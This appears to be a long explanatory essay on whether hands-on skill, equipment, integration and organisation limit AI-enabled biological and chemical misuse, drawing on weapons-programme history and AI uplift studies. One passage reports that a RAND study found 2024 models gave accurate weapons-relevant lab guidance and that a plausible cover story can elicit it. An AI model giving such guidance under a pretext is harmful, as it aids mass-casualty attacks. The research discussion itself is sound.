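# Physical barriers to AI-enabled misuse: hands-on skill, hardware and engineering as limits on harm

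## What stands between information and physical harm

AI-enabled misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to harm people or property. Chatbots and other AI systems can explain science, draft plans, write software and suggest why something has gone wrong. That is nearly everything a person needs for some kinds of misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks, which can be carried out entirely on computers. Other kinds, such as biological, chemical and armed drone attacks, require a physical weapon that works and reaches its target. Anyone attempting one needs materials, working equipment, hands-on skill and parts that function together. Anything that makes these hard to get is a physical barrier to misuse.

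Researchers disagree about how much protection the physical barriers give. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an online essay on AI and biological risk, links the answer to what makes a project difficult. AI helps a great deal when the hard part is finding information, but less, at least for now, when it is carrying out procedures that depend on feel, judgement and years of practice. Most projects involve both, so much of the dispute is about the proportions and how the easy and hard parts combine.

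### Threat models and uplift

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what stages, and what could stop them. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build one from four quantities: how many actors attempt a given kind of attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to get through every step, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying these gives the expected harm per year. Physical barriers mostly affect the chance of getting through every step, but they probably also reduce the number of actors, since a person who expects to fail in the laboratory may never start.

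Uplift is how much better a person performs with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. Murray and colleagues therefore first estimate a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask what AI adds. The choice of baseline affects the answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone. OpenAI's threshold for dangerous biological capability uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with other companies' thresholds. A useful website launched in 2023 would therefore count towards the baseline in the laboratory comparison but towards the uplift under OpenAI's threshold.

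Uplift also depends on a person's training. Novice uplift is the gain for people without training in a field, and expert uplift is the gain for people who already have it. Anterola and colleagues note that many evaluations measure novices, which makes the effect on trained people harder to judge.

### Four barriers that share a name

Discussions of "the physical barrier" tend to treat four obstacles as one. The first is access to materials and equipment, which laws, prices and suppliers' checks can restrict. The second is hands-on skill. The third is physical integration, which means getting materials, equipment, software and skills to work together. The fourth is organisation, which includes recruiting people, dividing tasks among them, keeping them supplied and letting them learn from each other.

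Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) argued in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* that policy debate had focused on access and digital information and neglected human practice and institutions. Synthetic biology aims to make living things easier to engineer, often by using standard parts, and many people inferred that anyone could assemble the parts once they were standard. Aircraft served as a counterexample at a workshop the three researchers held. Engineers systematically assemble aeroplanes from well-characterised parts, yet a member of the public could not build one, make it fly and run it as a commercial service.

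Student projects show the same thing on a small scale. In iGEM, an annual competition, teams of undergraduates design biological systems and try to make them work in living cells. Jefferson and colleagues cite an ethnography of one team in which a student had meant to combine computer modelling with some laboratory work, but lacked the hands-on skill and gave up the laboratory after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. Another ethnographer, Cockerton, followed two teams and described repeated rounds of designing, failing and redesigning, with standard parts that did not function reliably and results from one laboratory that another could not count on reproducing. Those students had parts, instructions and teachers, but integration held them up, and they faced engineering friction, which is the time, cost and repeated failure between a sound design and a working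 object.

The barriers also reinforce one another. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls create integration problems as well as restricting access. A covert programme that has to buy from scattered sources ends up with equipment that may not fit together, and solving that problem takes further research. Secrecy also weakens organisation, because the management habits that keep a group hidden keep its members from learning. A threat model that treats obtaining equipment as a single step would miss both effects.

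AI can plausibly help with each of the four barriers, but to very different degrees. A chatbot cannot supply a restricted material, but good advice might help someone find out sooner why two pieces of equipment do not work together. Whether AI can help someone who lacks hands-on skill depends on what kind of knowledge that skill involves.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, formulas or diagrams, and it includes everything in manuals, textbooks and chatbot answers. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by practice or from one another. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the standard example. Riders keep their balance by steering towards the side on which they are falling,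 but they learn to do this by practising rather than by reading the rule.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, the TEA laser, and concluded that the process was more like learning a language than collecting separate pieces of information. His later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do physically without being able to say how, such as balancing. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the sense of how to behave in traffic.

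Writers on biological weapons use a version of this scheme that Revill and Jefferson adapted in a 2014 paper, with the labels weak, somatic and communal:

- Weak tacit knowledge could be made explicit but stays unwritten, because the people who have it are unable or unwilling to write it down, or find it impractical.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill that a learner can acquire only by doing the thing, through trial and error or beside a master.
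- Communal tacit knowledge arises when experts from different disciplines work together, and exceeds what they know separately.

The two schemes match closely except in the last kind, where the difference matters for AI. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that nobody can currently foresee how to do the same for collective knowledge. Communal knowledge in the weapons literature is narrower and belongs to a team. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats it as a separate kind of knowledge that no single member fully possesses and that tends to vanish when the team splits up. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 article from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think that it can in principle fall under the weak or somatic headings. If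 they are right, enough documentation and practice could replace much of what a team knows, whereas on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view a lone actor with a very good AI assistant would still lack something that only a working group develops.

Collins remarks in his reply that all the kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person who lacks them and usually occur together, so a learner who is stuck cannot tell which is missing. Much of what the laser builders lacked turned out to be relational, tacit only because somebody was keeping a secret or an expert had not realised that a newcomer needed telling. A patient source of answers might fill this kind of gap, if the answer exists somewhere in writing or can be worked out. Years before the current chatbots, Revill and Jefferson concluded that information and communications technology had partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

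Tacit skills vary in how long they take to learn. Jia and colleagues place laboratory skills on a spectrum, from routine execution, which a beginner can pick up in days or weeks, to the expert judgement needed for failures that no document covers, which takes years. They want threat models to specify which skills a dangerous outcome requires. Some bodily skills come quickly with practice, and some expert judgement, however rare, may be unnecessary for doing harm.

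### Multiplying the stages

The simplest way to combine all this is to treat a project as a chain in which every stage must succeed. The chance of overall success is then the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here each p is the chance of passing that stage given success at all the earlier ones. Kremer (1993) used a similar idea in economics. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* models production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the product, and is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, output rises steeply with skill because small differences in reliability compound across tasks. Anterola and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to misuse.

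A hypothetical project, unrelated to any weapon, has four stages. The chance of success is 0.2 at planning, 0.5 at the second stage, 0.1 at the hands-on stage and 0.5 at the last.

| Case | Planning | Second stage | Hands-on work | Last stage | Whole project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| AI improves planning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Perfect planning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
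| Perfect hands-on work, no AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Without AI, the project succeeds once in 200 attempts. An AI system that raises the planning stage's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8 increases that to once in 50, and even perfect planning would increase it only to once in 40. The hands-on stage is the bottleneck, the stage that most limits the project's overall chance of success. Even if every other stage were certain to succeed, the project would still fail nine times in ten.

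The difficulty of the hands-on stage does not, however, shrink the relative gain. Planning became four times as reliable, so the whole project became four times as likely to succeed, whether the chance of success at the hands-on stage is 0.01 or 0.9. People who say that AI barely matters while the laboratory work is hard can therefore be describing the same row of the table as people who say that AI has quadrupled the risk, because the first group means the absolute change and the second means the relative one.

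The more useful description depends on how many people try. A single attempt has a 98% chance of failing even with AI. Across 200 separate attempts a year, AI raises the expected number of successes from one to four. Anterola and colleagues are right that large gains at the informational stages may leave the overall chance of success low while the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. But a low chance per attempt is reassuring only when there are few attempts or a success does limited damage.

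### Trying again

The table gives everyone one try per stage. Real people repeat what failed. If each try succeeds with chance p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the hands-on stage, with p at 0.1, ten tries raise the chance of success to about 0.65, and 22 tries raise it to about 0.90. With ten tries at this stage and no help from AI, the original project's overall chance of success rises from 0.005 to about 0.033. Persistence at the bottleneck can therefore help more than even perfect planning. Adding AI-assisted planning raises the overall chance to 0.13, because the two gains multiply.

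That result depends on demanding conditions. The person has to notice a failure soon after it happens. Somebody who cannot tell a failed step from a successful one finds the failure only at the end, if at all, and then has to repeat the whole project. Ten complete runs, each with a 0.005 chance of success, give a chance of about 0.05 that at least one succeeds, and they use ten times the resources of a single run. The person also needs enough money, materials and time to retry, and has to accept the added risk of being caught. Hong and colleagues allowed their novices unlimited attempts in a fully equipped laboratory, which is more than many covert actors could count on.

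The condition people most easily forget is that the tries must be independent. Suppose only one person in ten can do the hands-on work. The success rate is 0.1 after the first try and still 0.1 after the hundredth, because the same nine people keep failing for the same reason. Practice can raise the rate, since a person who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. Advice could matter a good deal here, because a correct diagnosis lets the person try something different instead of repeating the mistake, though a wrong one wastes materials and patience.

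### Where the model breaks

Some forecasters distrust estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory wiki Arbital, uses an example from Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination.

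A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster supposed, so the forecaster should have raised the chances for the later stages. The same holds for misuse, because someone who has completed one difficult piece of laboratory work has shown skill and patience that will help with the next. If two stages each stop 90% of people, one person in a hundred passes both when the stages stop people independently, but one in ten does when they stop the same people. Multiplying the chances gives the right answer in both cases if the second number is the chance for those who passed the first stage, which is 0.1 when the stages are independent and 1 when they stop the same people. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the chances separately for each level of actor, though they concede that experts' estimates may still miss some of the dependence. Murray and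 colleagues raise a related objection to work that puts numbers on safety arguments, where simple ways of combining the parts often treat them as independent when they are not.

Arbital lists other ways to get an answer that is too low. People tend to give middling probabilities, so dividing a project into enough stages can make it look hopeless. Ten stages at 0.7 each give an overall chance of less than 3%. Analysts also overlook alternative routes through a stage. The formula for repeated tries applies here too, with routes in place of attempts, so two independent routes with a chance of 0.1 each give 0.19. Anterola and colleagues warn that a single small number for a stage with several routes understates the risk. The Arbital article quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method entirely. That seems too strong, since estimating each stage for the right actor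 and counting the alternatives would address most of the problem.

Another weakness is that the table changed planning but left the hands-on stage at 0.1, as though AI advice could not improve laboratory work. One way it could is by freeing time for practice. *O-Ring Automation*, a 2026 economics paper by Gans and Goldfarb, models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the others. Likewise, a novice who no longer needs weeks of reading can spend that time practising. Advice can also help with hands-on work directly, through troubleshooting, and Hong and colleagues estimated that novices with AI were more likely to advance through the intermediate steps. If AI raised the hands-on stage only from 0.1 to 0.2 while raising planning to 0.8, the figure for the whole project would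 rise to 0.04, an eightfold gain instead of a fourfold one.

Bad advice has the opposite effect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert cannot recognise. A plan with such errors looks successful until it fails in the lab. The 0.8 in the table therefore has to refer to a plan that is sound, not just one that convinces its reader.

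Anterola and colleagues could draw on incident reports and simulated networks for their estimates of cyberattacks. For biological attacks, they found almost nothing to check an estimate against, because sophisticated attempts in the modern era are so rare, and they describe the stage probabilities as structured expert judgement. The probabilities also change over time. They regard the physical barriers as real today but eroding as laboratory automation and design software improve.

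### Three positions

The positions in the dispute emphasise different parts of this model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that hands-on skill, integration and organisation still limit misuse, and that assessments built around access to information exaggerate the threat. Jia and colleagues answer that the simplest harmful projects need only basic laboratory skills, which very many people can learn, so inexperience is not a reliable barrier. A third view, which draws on Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), is that how much these barriers limit misuse depends on who is acting, because the hardest step must be much harder to stop a strong actor than a weak one.

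## The case that hands-on work still limits misuse

This argument predates chatbots and comes from the history of weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, technicians and managers with Kathleen Vogel, who studies how governments assess such threats. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She calls bioweapons work "difficult, protracted, and expensive" and says the results rarely matched the investment.

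The argument has four steps:

1. A working weapon takes know-how that documents do not carry.
2. Much of that know-how belongs to teams and institutions.
3. Groups that work in secret have great trouble building such teams.
4. Better information therefore changes the outcome only a little.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties, not just contaminate a small area, as she explained in her reply to reviews of her book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). By that standard, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded. She left out a religious group's 1984 attack in Oregon because it had a smaller aim. Her history therefore provides little evidence about how hard small attacks are.

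### What documents leave out

The best evidence comes from the Soviet programme, where one institute would design a weapon and another would produce it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described one such transfer on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*). The second institute, which had specialists and state funding, received a sample and 400 pages of documentation, tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to help in person, but production still took three more years, and the product differed from the original because the process had to change to suit the new site.

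Learning took years even with good teachers. The leading civilian scientists who staffed a new Soviet facility in the 1970s needed about five years to learn the work, though weapons scientists from another site trained them. The Americans, who had no predecessors to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. She also cites interviews from the 1990s in which American nuclear weapons scientists said that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years.

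Civilian laboratories also have trouble reproducing work that depends on hands-on skill. Vogel studied a 2002 experiment in New York that some people feared would serve as a blueprint for terrorists. A postdoctoral researcher from Belgium spent about a year in that laboratory and mastered one step that looked routine, but he could not reproduce his work after he returned home.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could repeat their work. A Russian scientist told her that it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know, until he decided that it was not so simple. American scientists changed their minds in the same way. Their second answers may be better, since they had thought harder about them. But Nate Silver also went stage by stage when he gave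 Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. An expert who lists every requirement can also easily forget that some have substitutes.

It is also unclear how much of this time a terrorist would need. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and a reviewer in the roundtable, pointed out that armies want precision, predictable effects and protection for their own troops, but people bent on mass killing can do without these. He added that an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been different. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the material was still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her reply supports her definition of a weapon but does little to address Hymans's concern about deaths.

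### Knowledge that belongs to a group

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took the idea of tacit knowledge furthest, in a 1995 journal article on nuclear weapons that they summarised in the British newspaper The Independent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected that producing the nuclear material would be hard but turning it into a bomb would be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

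MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if weapons design depends on skills people hold, those skills can be lost when the people are gone. Documents would survive a long halt in design work, but the judgement needed to use them would fade as designers retired without training successors, so the world could, in a sense, "uninvent" the bomb. Something similar happened on a small scale in the early 2000s, when the US government tried to resume some production for its Trident missile warheads. Eden and colleagues recount that the loss of specialists after the Cold War caused problems and raised costs. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) still lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Reversal would remain possible, though, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself expects that Soviet weapons scientists, 30 years out of practice,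 would recover their skills faster than newcomers could acquire them.

Her distinction between personal and communal knowledge matters for policy. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to Iran or North Korea. She agreed with this at first, but her interviews persuaded her that it suited institutes where the important knowledge was personal and was risky where teams held that knowledge, because the grants kept those teams together and their skills fresh.

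Acquiring another team's equipment or designs does not bring the team's knowledge with them. Libya obtained nuclear equipment and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but the equipment stayed in its crates because nobody there knew how to use it. The Soviet Union had brilliant physicists and a bomb programme already under way when its spies obtained American design information, but its scientists still had to redo the calculations and laboratory work they had hoped to skip. According to *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012), at least half of the attempts to build nuclear weapons begun since 1970 have failed outright, and most of the successful ones took far longer than expected.

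### What secrecy does to a team

The Soviet biological programme was the largest test of whether money can overcome these problems. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts its size at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, and reports that a billion-dollar five-year plan was approved in 1987. Scientists could rise through four levels of secrecy. Newcomers were ordered not to talk to staff in the laboratory next door, and few people knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute.

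Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the roundtable that fragmentation, secrecy and political interference wasted much of the Soviet programme's effort. By the 1960s, it had achieved about as much as the American programme, despite a 20-year head start. It expanded greatly in the 1970s and 1980s but never produced the new generation of weapons its leaders wanted.

The Soviet programme did produce weapons, however, and two reviewers wondered how such a badly run programme had managed to. Hymans suggested that its size let scientists avoid Moscow's oversight. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley denied that they had much autonomy and credited facility directors and politicians who found ways around the system. Her own account therefore implies that capable people could sometimes overcome bad organisation.

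Iraq began with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime replaced them with ruling-party loyalists and often interfered violently. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that Iraq never produced a working weapon. Smithson emphasises that after the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents and put them into weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because a weapon can exist without meeting the mass-casualty standard. But recording Iraq only as a failure in a threat model would understate how far its programme got.

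Unlike Iraq's programme, South Africa's was free from political control, and its director used that freedom for personal gain. A dentist ran one of its facilities and owed the job to his loyalty to the director. Yet Hymans notes that the programme did supply weapons for assassinations, which was the main thing its government asked of it.

These stories also suggest that the programmes may have failed because of bad managers, in which case the next group could succeed with a good one. When the podcast's host raised this possibility, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy itself produces bad management. Leaders who fear betrayal promote loyal people over able ones, and incompetent managers then add more secrecy to hide their failures. Her answer works well for Iraq but only partly for South Africa, where secrecy may have sheltered the director's corruption without causing it.

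Of the five, Aum Shinrikyo is the most like the groups people now fear AI could help, because it was private and had money and some scientific training. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, reports that by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in a neighbouring field but lacked tacit knowledge of the work he took on. The cult attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, which appear to have harmed nobody. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

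Most of what outsiders know about that programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and based on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of that research, finds "both comfort and concern" in it. It is comforting that so much went wrong that removing any single obstacle would probably not have been enough. But the cult's bungling seems to have mattered as much as the inherent difficulty, and later groups may be less inept. Despite its failures, secrecy and erratic leader, Aum kept trying, and in 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon.

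Five programmes, all over by the mid-1990s, are weak evidence for a general rule. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework has more explanatory factors (eight) than cases, so comparing the cases cannot show how much each factor mattered. A review published by H-Diplo/ISSF notes that detailed information on most programmes is scarce and that academic case studies are largely retrospective. Events since then add little evidence. According to a University of Maryland retrospective, several prominent Americans predicted after Aum that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. None did, which is consistent with high barriers but also with few groups having tried.

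The Soviet transfer and the slow American start are better evidence than Iraq or Aum, because the people involved were competent. They support the claim that the know-how takes years to acquire. They do not show that nobody else could acquire it, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim this. When another reviewer in the roundtable suggested letting hostile groups waste their efforts on biological weapons, she objected that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

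### What an AI tutor changes

Vogel thinks governments have been slow to absorb this history. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal in 2013, she warned of "blind spots" in intelligence assessments of bioweapons. In a talk that year, which Patel wrote up, she argued that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson likewise found, in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* (2014), that discussions of weapons programmes often marginalised tacit knowledge. Exaggerating how easy such weapons are to make can also do harm. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his group became interested in them because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them.

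Ben Ouagrham-Gormley likens the alarm about AI to earlier alarm about the internet, which in her view spread only what people could put into words. Researchers have reported that drug-design software proposed tens of thousands of potentially lethal molecules, but she told Hear This Idea that nobody had made any of them. She also argues that new tools demand new expertise to solve the problems they create (George Mason University, 2024). A novice whose experiment fails may be unable to tell whether the tool or the user was at fault. Second Thoughts adds that most evaluations of AI models in biology test textbook knowledge, and few measure whether access to AI changes the results of laboratory work.

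Unlike a library, though, an AI tutor can answer follow-up questions at any hour, so it might fill some of the gaps that held up Collins's laser builders. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes scientists who ask colleagues how they solved a problem, find that the same solution fails in their own laboratory, and have to devise another. A tutor can keep suggesting alternatives, as long as the user notices the failure and describes it accurately. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, go further and argue that much of the supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words.

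Some know-how can also be passed on without being put into words. When the podcast's host asked about a machine that could look at a dish of cells and tell whether they were healthy, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that technology could capture that kind of knowledge. She was probably too sceptical. Image-recognition systems learn from examples, so they can pick up distinctions that experts make but cannot explain. Second Thoughts, which also argues that tacit knowledge is a real barrier today, says AI systems can already provide live video feedback on laboratory work. Still, being told about a mistake is different from having the skill to avoid it. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues directly tested how far advice improves a beginner's bench work.

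The claims about teams and secrecy may be weaker than the historical cases suggest. A group that cannot recruit a specialist, or does not dare to, might get some of the same advice from an AI model. People who cannot consult each other because of secrecy could each consult the model separately. This would not replace the knowledge of a long-established team, but it could reduce the number of people a leader has to find, trust and manage. It would also create a new risk of exposure, because the company running the model can watch for such questions.

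Much of what went wrong in these programmes had causes that advice cannot fix, such as leaders promoting loyalists, stealing the budget or punishing people who brought bad news. A tutor also has trouble replacing a demonstration. Western physicists during the Cold War disbelieved the high values that Soviet colleagues reported for the quality of sapphire. After it ended, a former Soviet scientist came to Britain and showed how he obtained them. The trick was simple to explain, yet the British team needed about a year to match his results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that scientists persist through repeated failures because they have seen somebody else succeed. An AI system's assurance that something will work is a weaker reason to persist, especially if the system has been wrong before.

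Better information is therefore likely to make the least difference to a person who starts with no skills, no colleagues and no way to recognise a mistake. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that a civilian biologist has less to learn than a complete novice, and a former weapons scientist less still. Some people with laboratory experience think even the novice's difficulties are exaggerated. One reader of the Second Thoughts essay, who had worked with DNA, objected that most of the handling it describes takes only basic coordination and first-year university knowledge.

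## The case that this limit is overrated

Two groups of researchers have developed that reader's complaint into a full argument. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments treat tacit knowledge as a barrier without good grounds and may create a false sense of security. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio object to the term "tacit knowledge" itself, which they say lumps together skills that take days to learn and skills that take years.

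### The man who taught himself

Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to Anders Behring Breivik, a far-right extremist who bombed the Norwegian government's headquarters in July 2011 and then murdered 69 people at a youth camp. Breivik had no real scientific training. Working alone from sources he found online, he planned a bomb, gathered the materials, did difficult chemical work and assembled a device that exploded. He also kept notes, partly as a record and partly to guide imitators. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia scholar's commentary on the RAND paper, the notes show that written instructions were not enough, because he had to choose between alternatives to suit his circumstances and repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems.

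Brent and McKelvey use Breivik's case to show that public information, persistence and learning from failure can substitute for formal expertise. They add that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory biology that worries them. If an untrained man could teach himself to do it, a lack of training is little reassurance that others would fail at the easier biology.

A year before the attack, Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, had argued nearly the opposite about Islamist terrorists. He distinguished abstract technical knowledge from practical knowledge gained through experience, and doubted that the internet could replace training camps and practice. Breivik is a counterexample to the claim about camps, but he still gained practical experience, by himself, through trial and error. His case is therefore strong evidence that such work doesn't always take a teacher or a team,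 but it does almost nothing to show that hands-on skill is unnecessary.

The work also took Breivik more effort than he expected. He told the court that he had meant to build three bombs, according to Views and News' *Royal Palace was Breivik's third target* (2012). In June 2011, weeks before the attack, he cut the plan to one because problems had arisen, he was short of material and the work was "much more difficult than I had thought". The Independent reported the same admission. These difficulties prevented two of the three bombs, but the third killed eight people. The barrier made the attack smaller without preventing it, an effect that a threat model would miss if it recorded only success or failure.

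A single success also leaves the odds almost unknown. The success rate would be 10% if ten people had tried something similar and 0.1% if a thousand had, but the public record would look much the same if the others gave up without reporting their attempts.

Statistics on terrorism do not show how often technical difficulty stops attackers. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) drew on a database of 120 individuals in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2014. Of the lone-actor plots that the project examined, 76% killed nobody and 58% injured nobody, according to IBTimes UK's *Far-right lone wolves 'pose greater threat' than Islamists acting alone*. Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* describes separate research in which 30% of lone attackers completed their plan, compared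 with 41% of those in groups. However, police and security services had stopped most of the plots, and an arrest does not show whether the attacker could have done the technical work. People who gave up before anyone noticed them are also unlikely to appear in such data.

Brent and McKelvey use Breivik as an illustration and do not estimate how often people like him succeed. This is fair, because one person managing without formal training is enough to show that an assessment is wrong to treat it as a strict requirement. But to show that assessments underestimate the risk by a lot, Brent and McKelvey would need some idea of the success rate.

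The inference from chemistry to biology is weaker. Second Thoughts points out that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, but in biology an unwanted organism multiplies and can take over a culture within hours. Someone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to find out why the work kept failing, if they ever did. Breivik learned by trial and error, which works only if the learner can recognize mistakes. Comparing the complexity of the operations therefore misses the possibility that biology could be harder to learn alone even if its operations were simpler than his.

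Breivik also had no chatbot and used the internet of 2011, so his case is evidence about the baseline risk, not about uplift from AI. If people like him can already succeed without AI, the total risk is higher than the assessments assume, but AI can add less to it. Brent and McKelvey therefore need other evidence for their claim that AI raises the risk, and they take it from what the models can put into words.

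### Putting know-how into words

Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, know-how stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They break the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether an AI model could give useful guidance on each. They think past efforts to document work with dangerous pathogens suggest that much of it can be conveyed in text. They use these efforts and Breivik's notes to list "elements of success" that a language model can describe, such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures.

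To test the idea, Brent and McKelvey held long conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance through a demanding laboratory task relevant to weapons. The University of Virginia commentary lists two further reasons for their concern: the guidance carries over to other tasks, and a plausible cover story can get a model to give it. In a June 2025 preprint, Brent and McKelvey also criticized the usual tests for overlooking how much AI helps people who already have skills, and warned that better tests might already come too late to make a difference.

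Some of what AI companies call tacit knowledge is easy to put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". An outsider could answer the tacit knowledge questions only by tracking down the right researchers, and only people who have tried the procedure would know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. Every model in the comparison scored above 63%, the 80th percentile score for experts with doctorates, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. An answer that fits in a multiple-choice test is weak tacit knowledge at most, and the models had evidently learned or worked out much of it.

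The test does not measure bodily skill. Ho and Berg's (2025) review for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, makes the same point about most of the companies' tests, including trials in which people used a model but produced only text. Ho and Berg still suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of bodily skill, because expert virologists discussing the risks do not seem to rank it well above other obstacles. They think high scores should at least somewhat change the view of anyone who regards tacit knowledge in the broad sense as the bottleneck.

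The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI models can now troubleshoot in real time over video and audio, and can supply some practical expertise that people usually gain only in a laboratory. It says these abilities have led some experts to conclude that AI makes biological or chemical weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does.

Still, Brent and McKelvey's conversations tested the quality of the guidance, not whether a beginner could carry it out. The two researchers could also judge whether an answer was right, which a beginner often cannot do. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed beginners' conversations with models during a 2025 laboratory trial and found frequent incorrect advice, while granting that tacit knowledge "goes a long way" in making any procedure work. Defining a skill as explicit once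 someone has described it does not shorten the time it takes to learn.

### How long each skill takes

Jia and colleagues address learning time directly. Their essay, which draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, divides their spectrum of skills into five steps and estimates how long each takes to acquire:

| Skill | Time to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
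| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They accept that the last kind of skill is a genuine barrier, because it often takes years of practice with mentors whom most people cannot find. They think critics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley overstate the whole barrier by grouping basic techniques with this kind of skill. Beginners can become competent in the basics within weeks, they argue, because training material is plentiful and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

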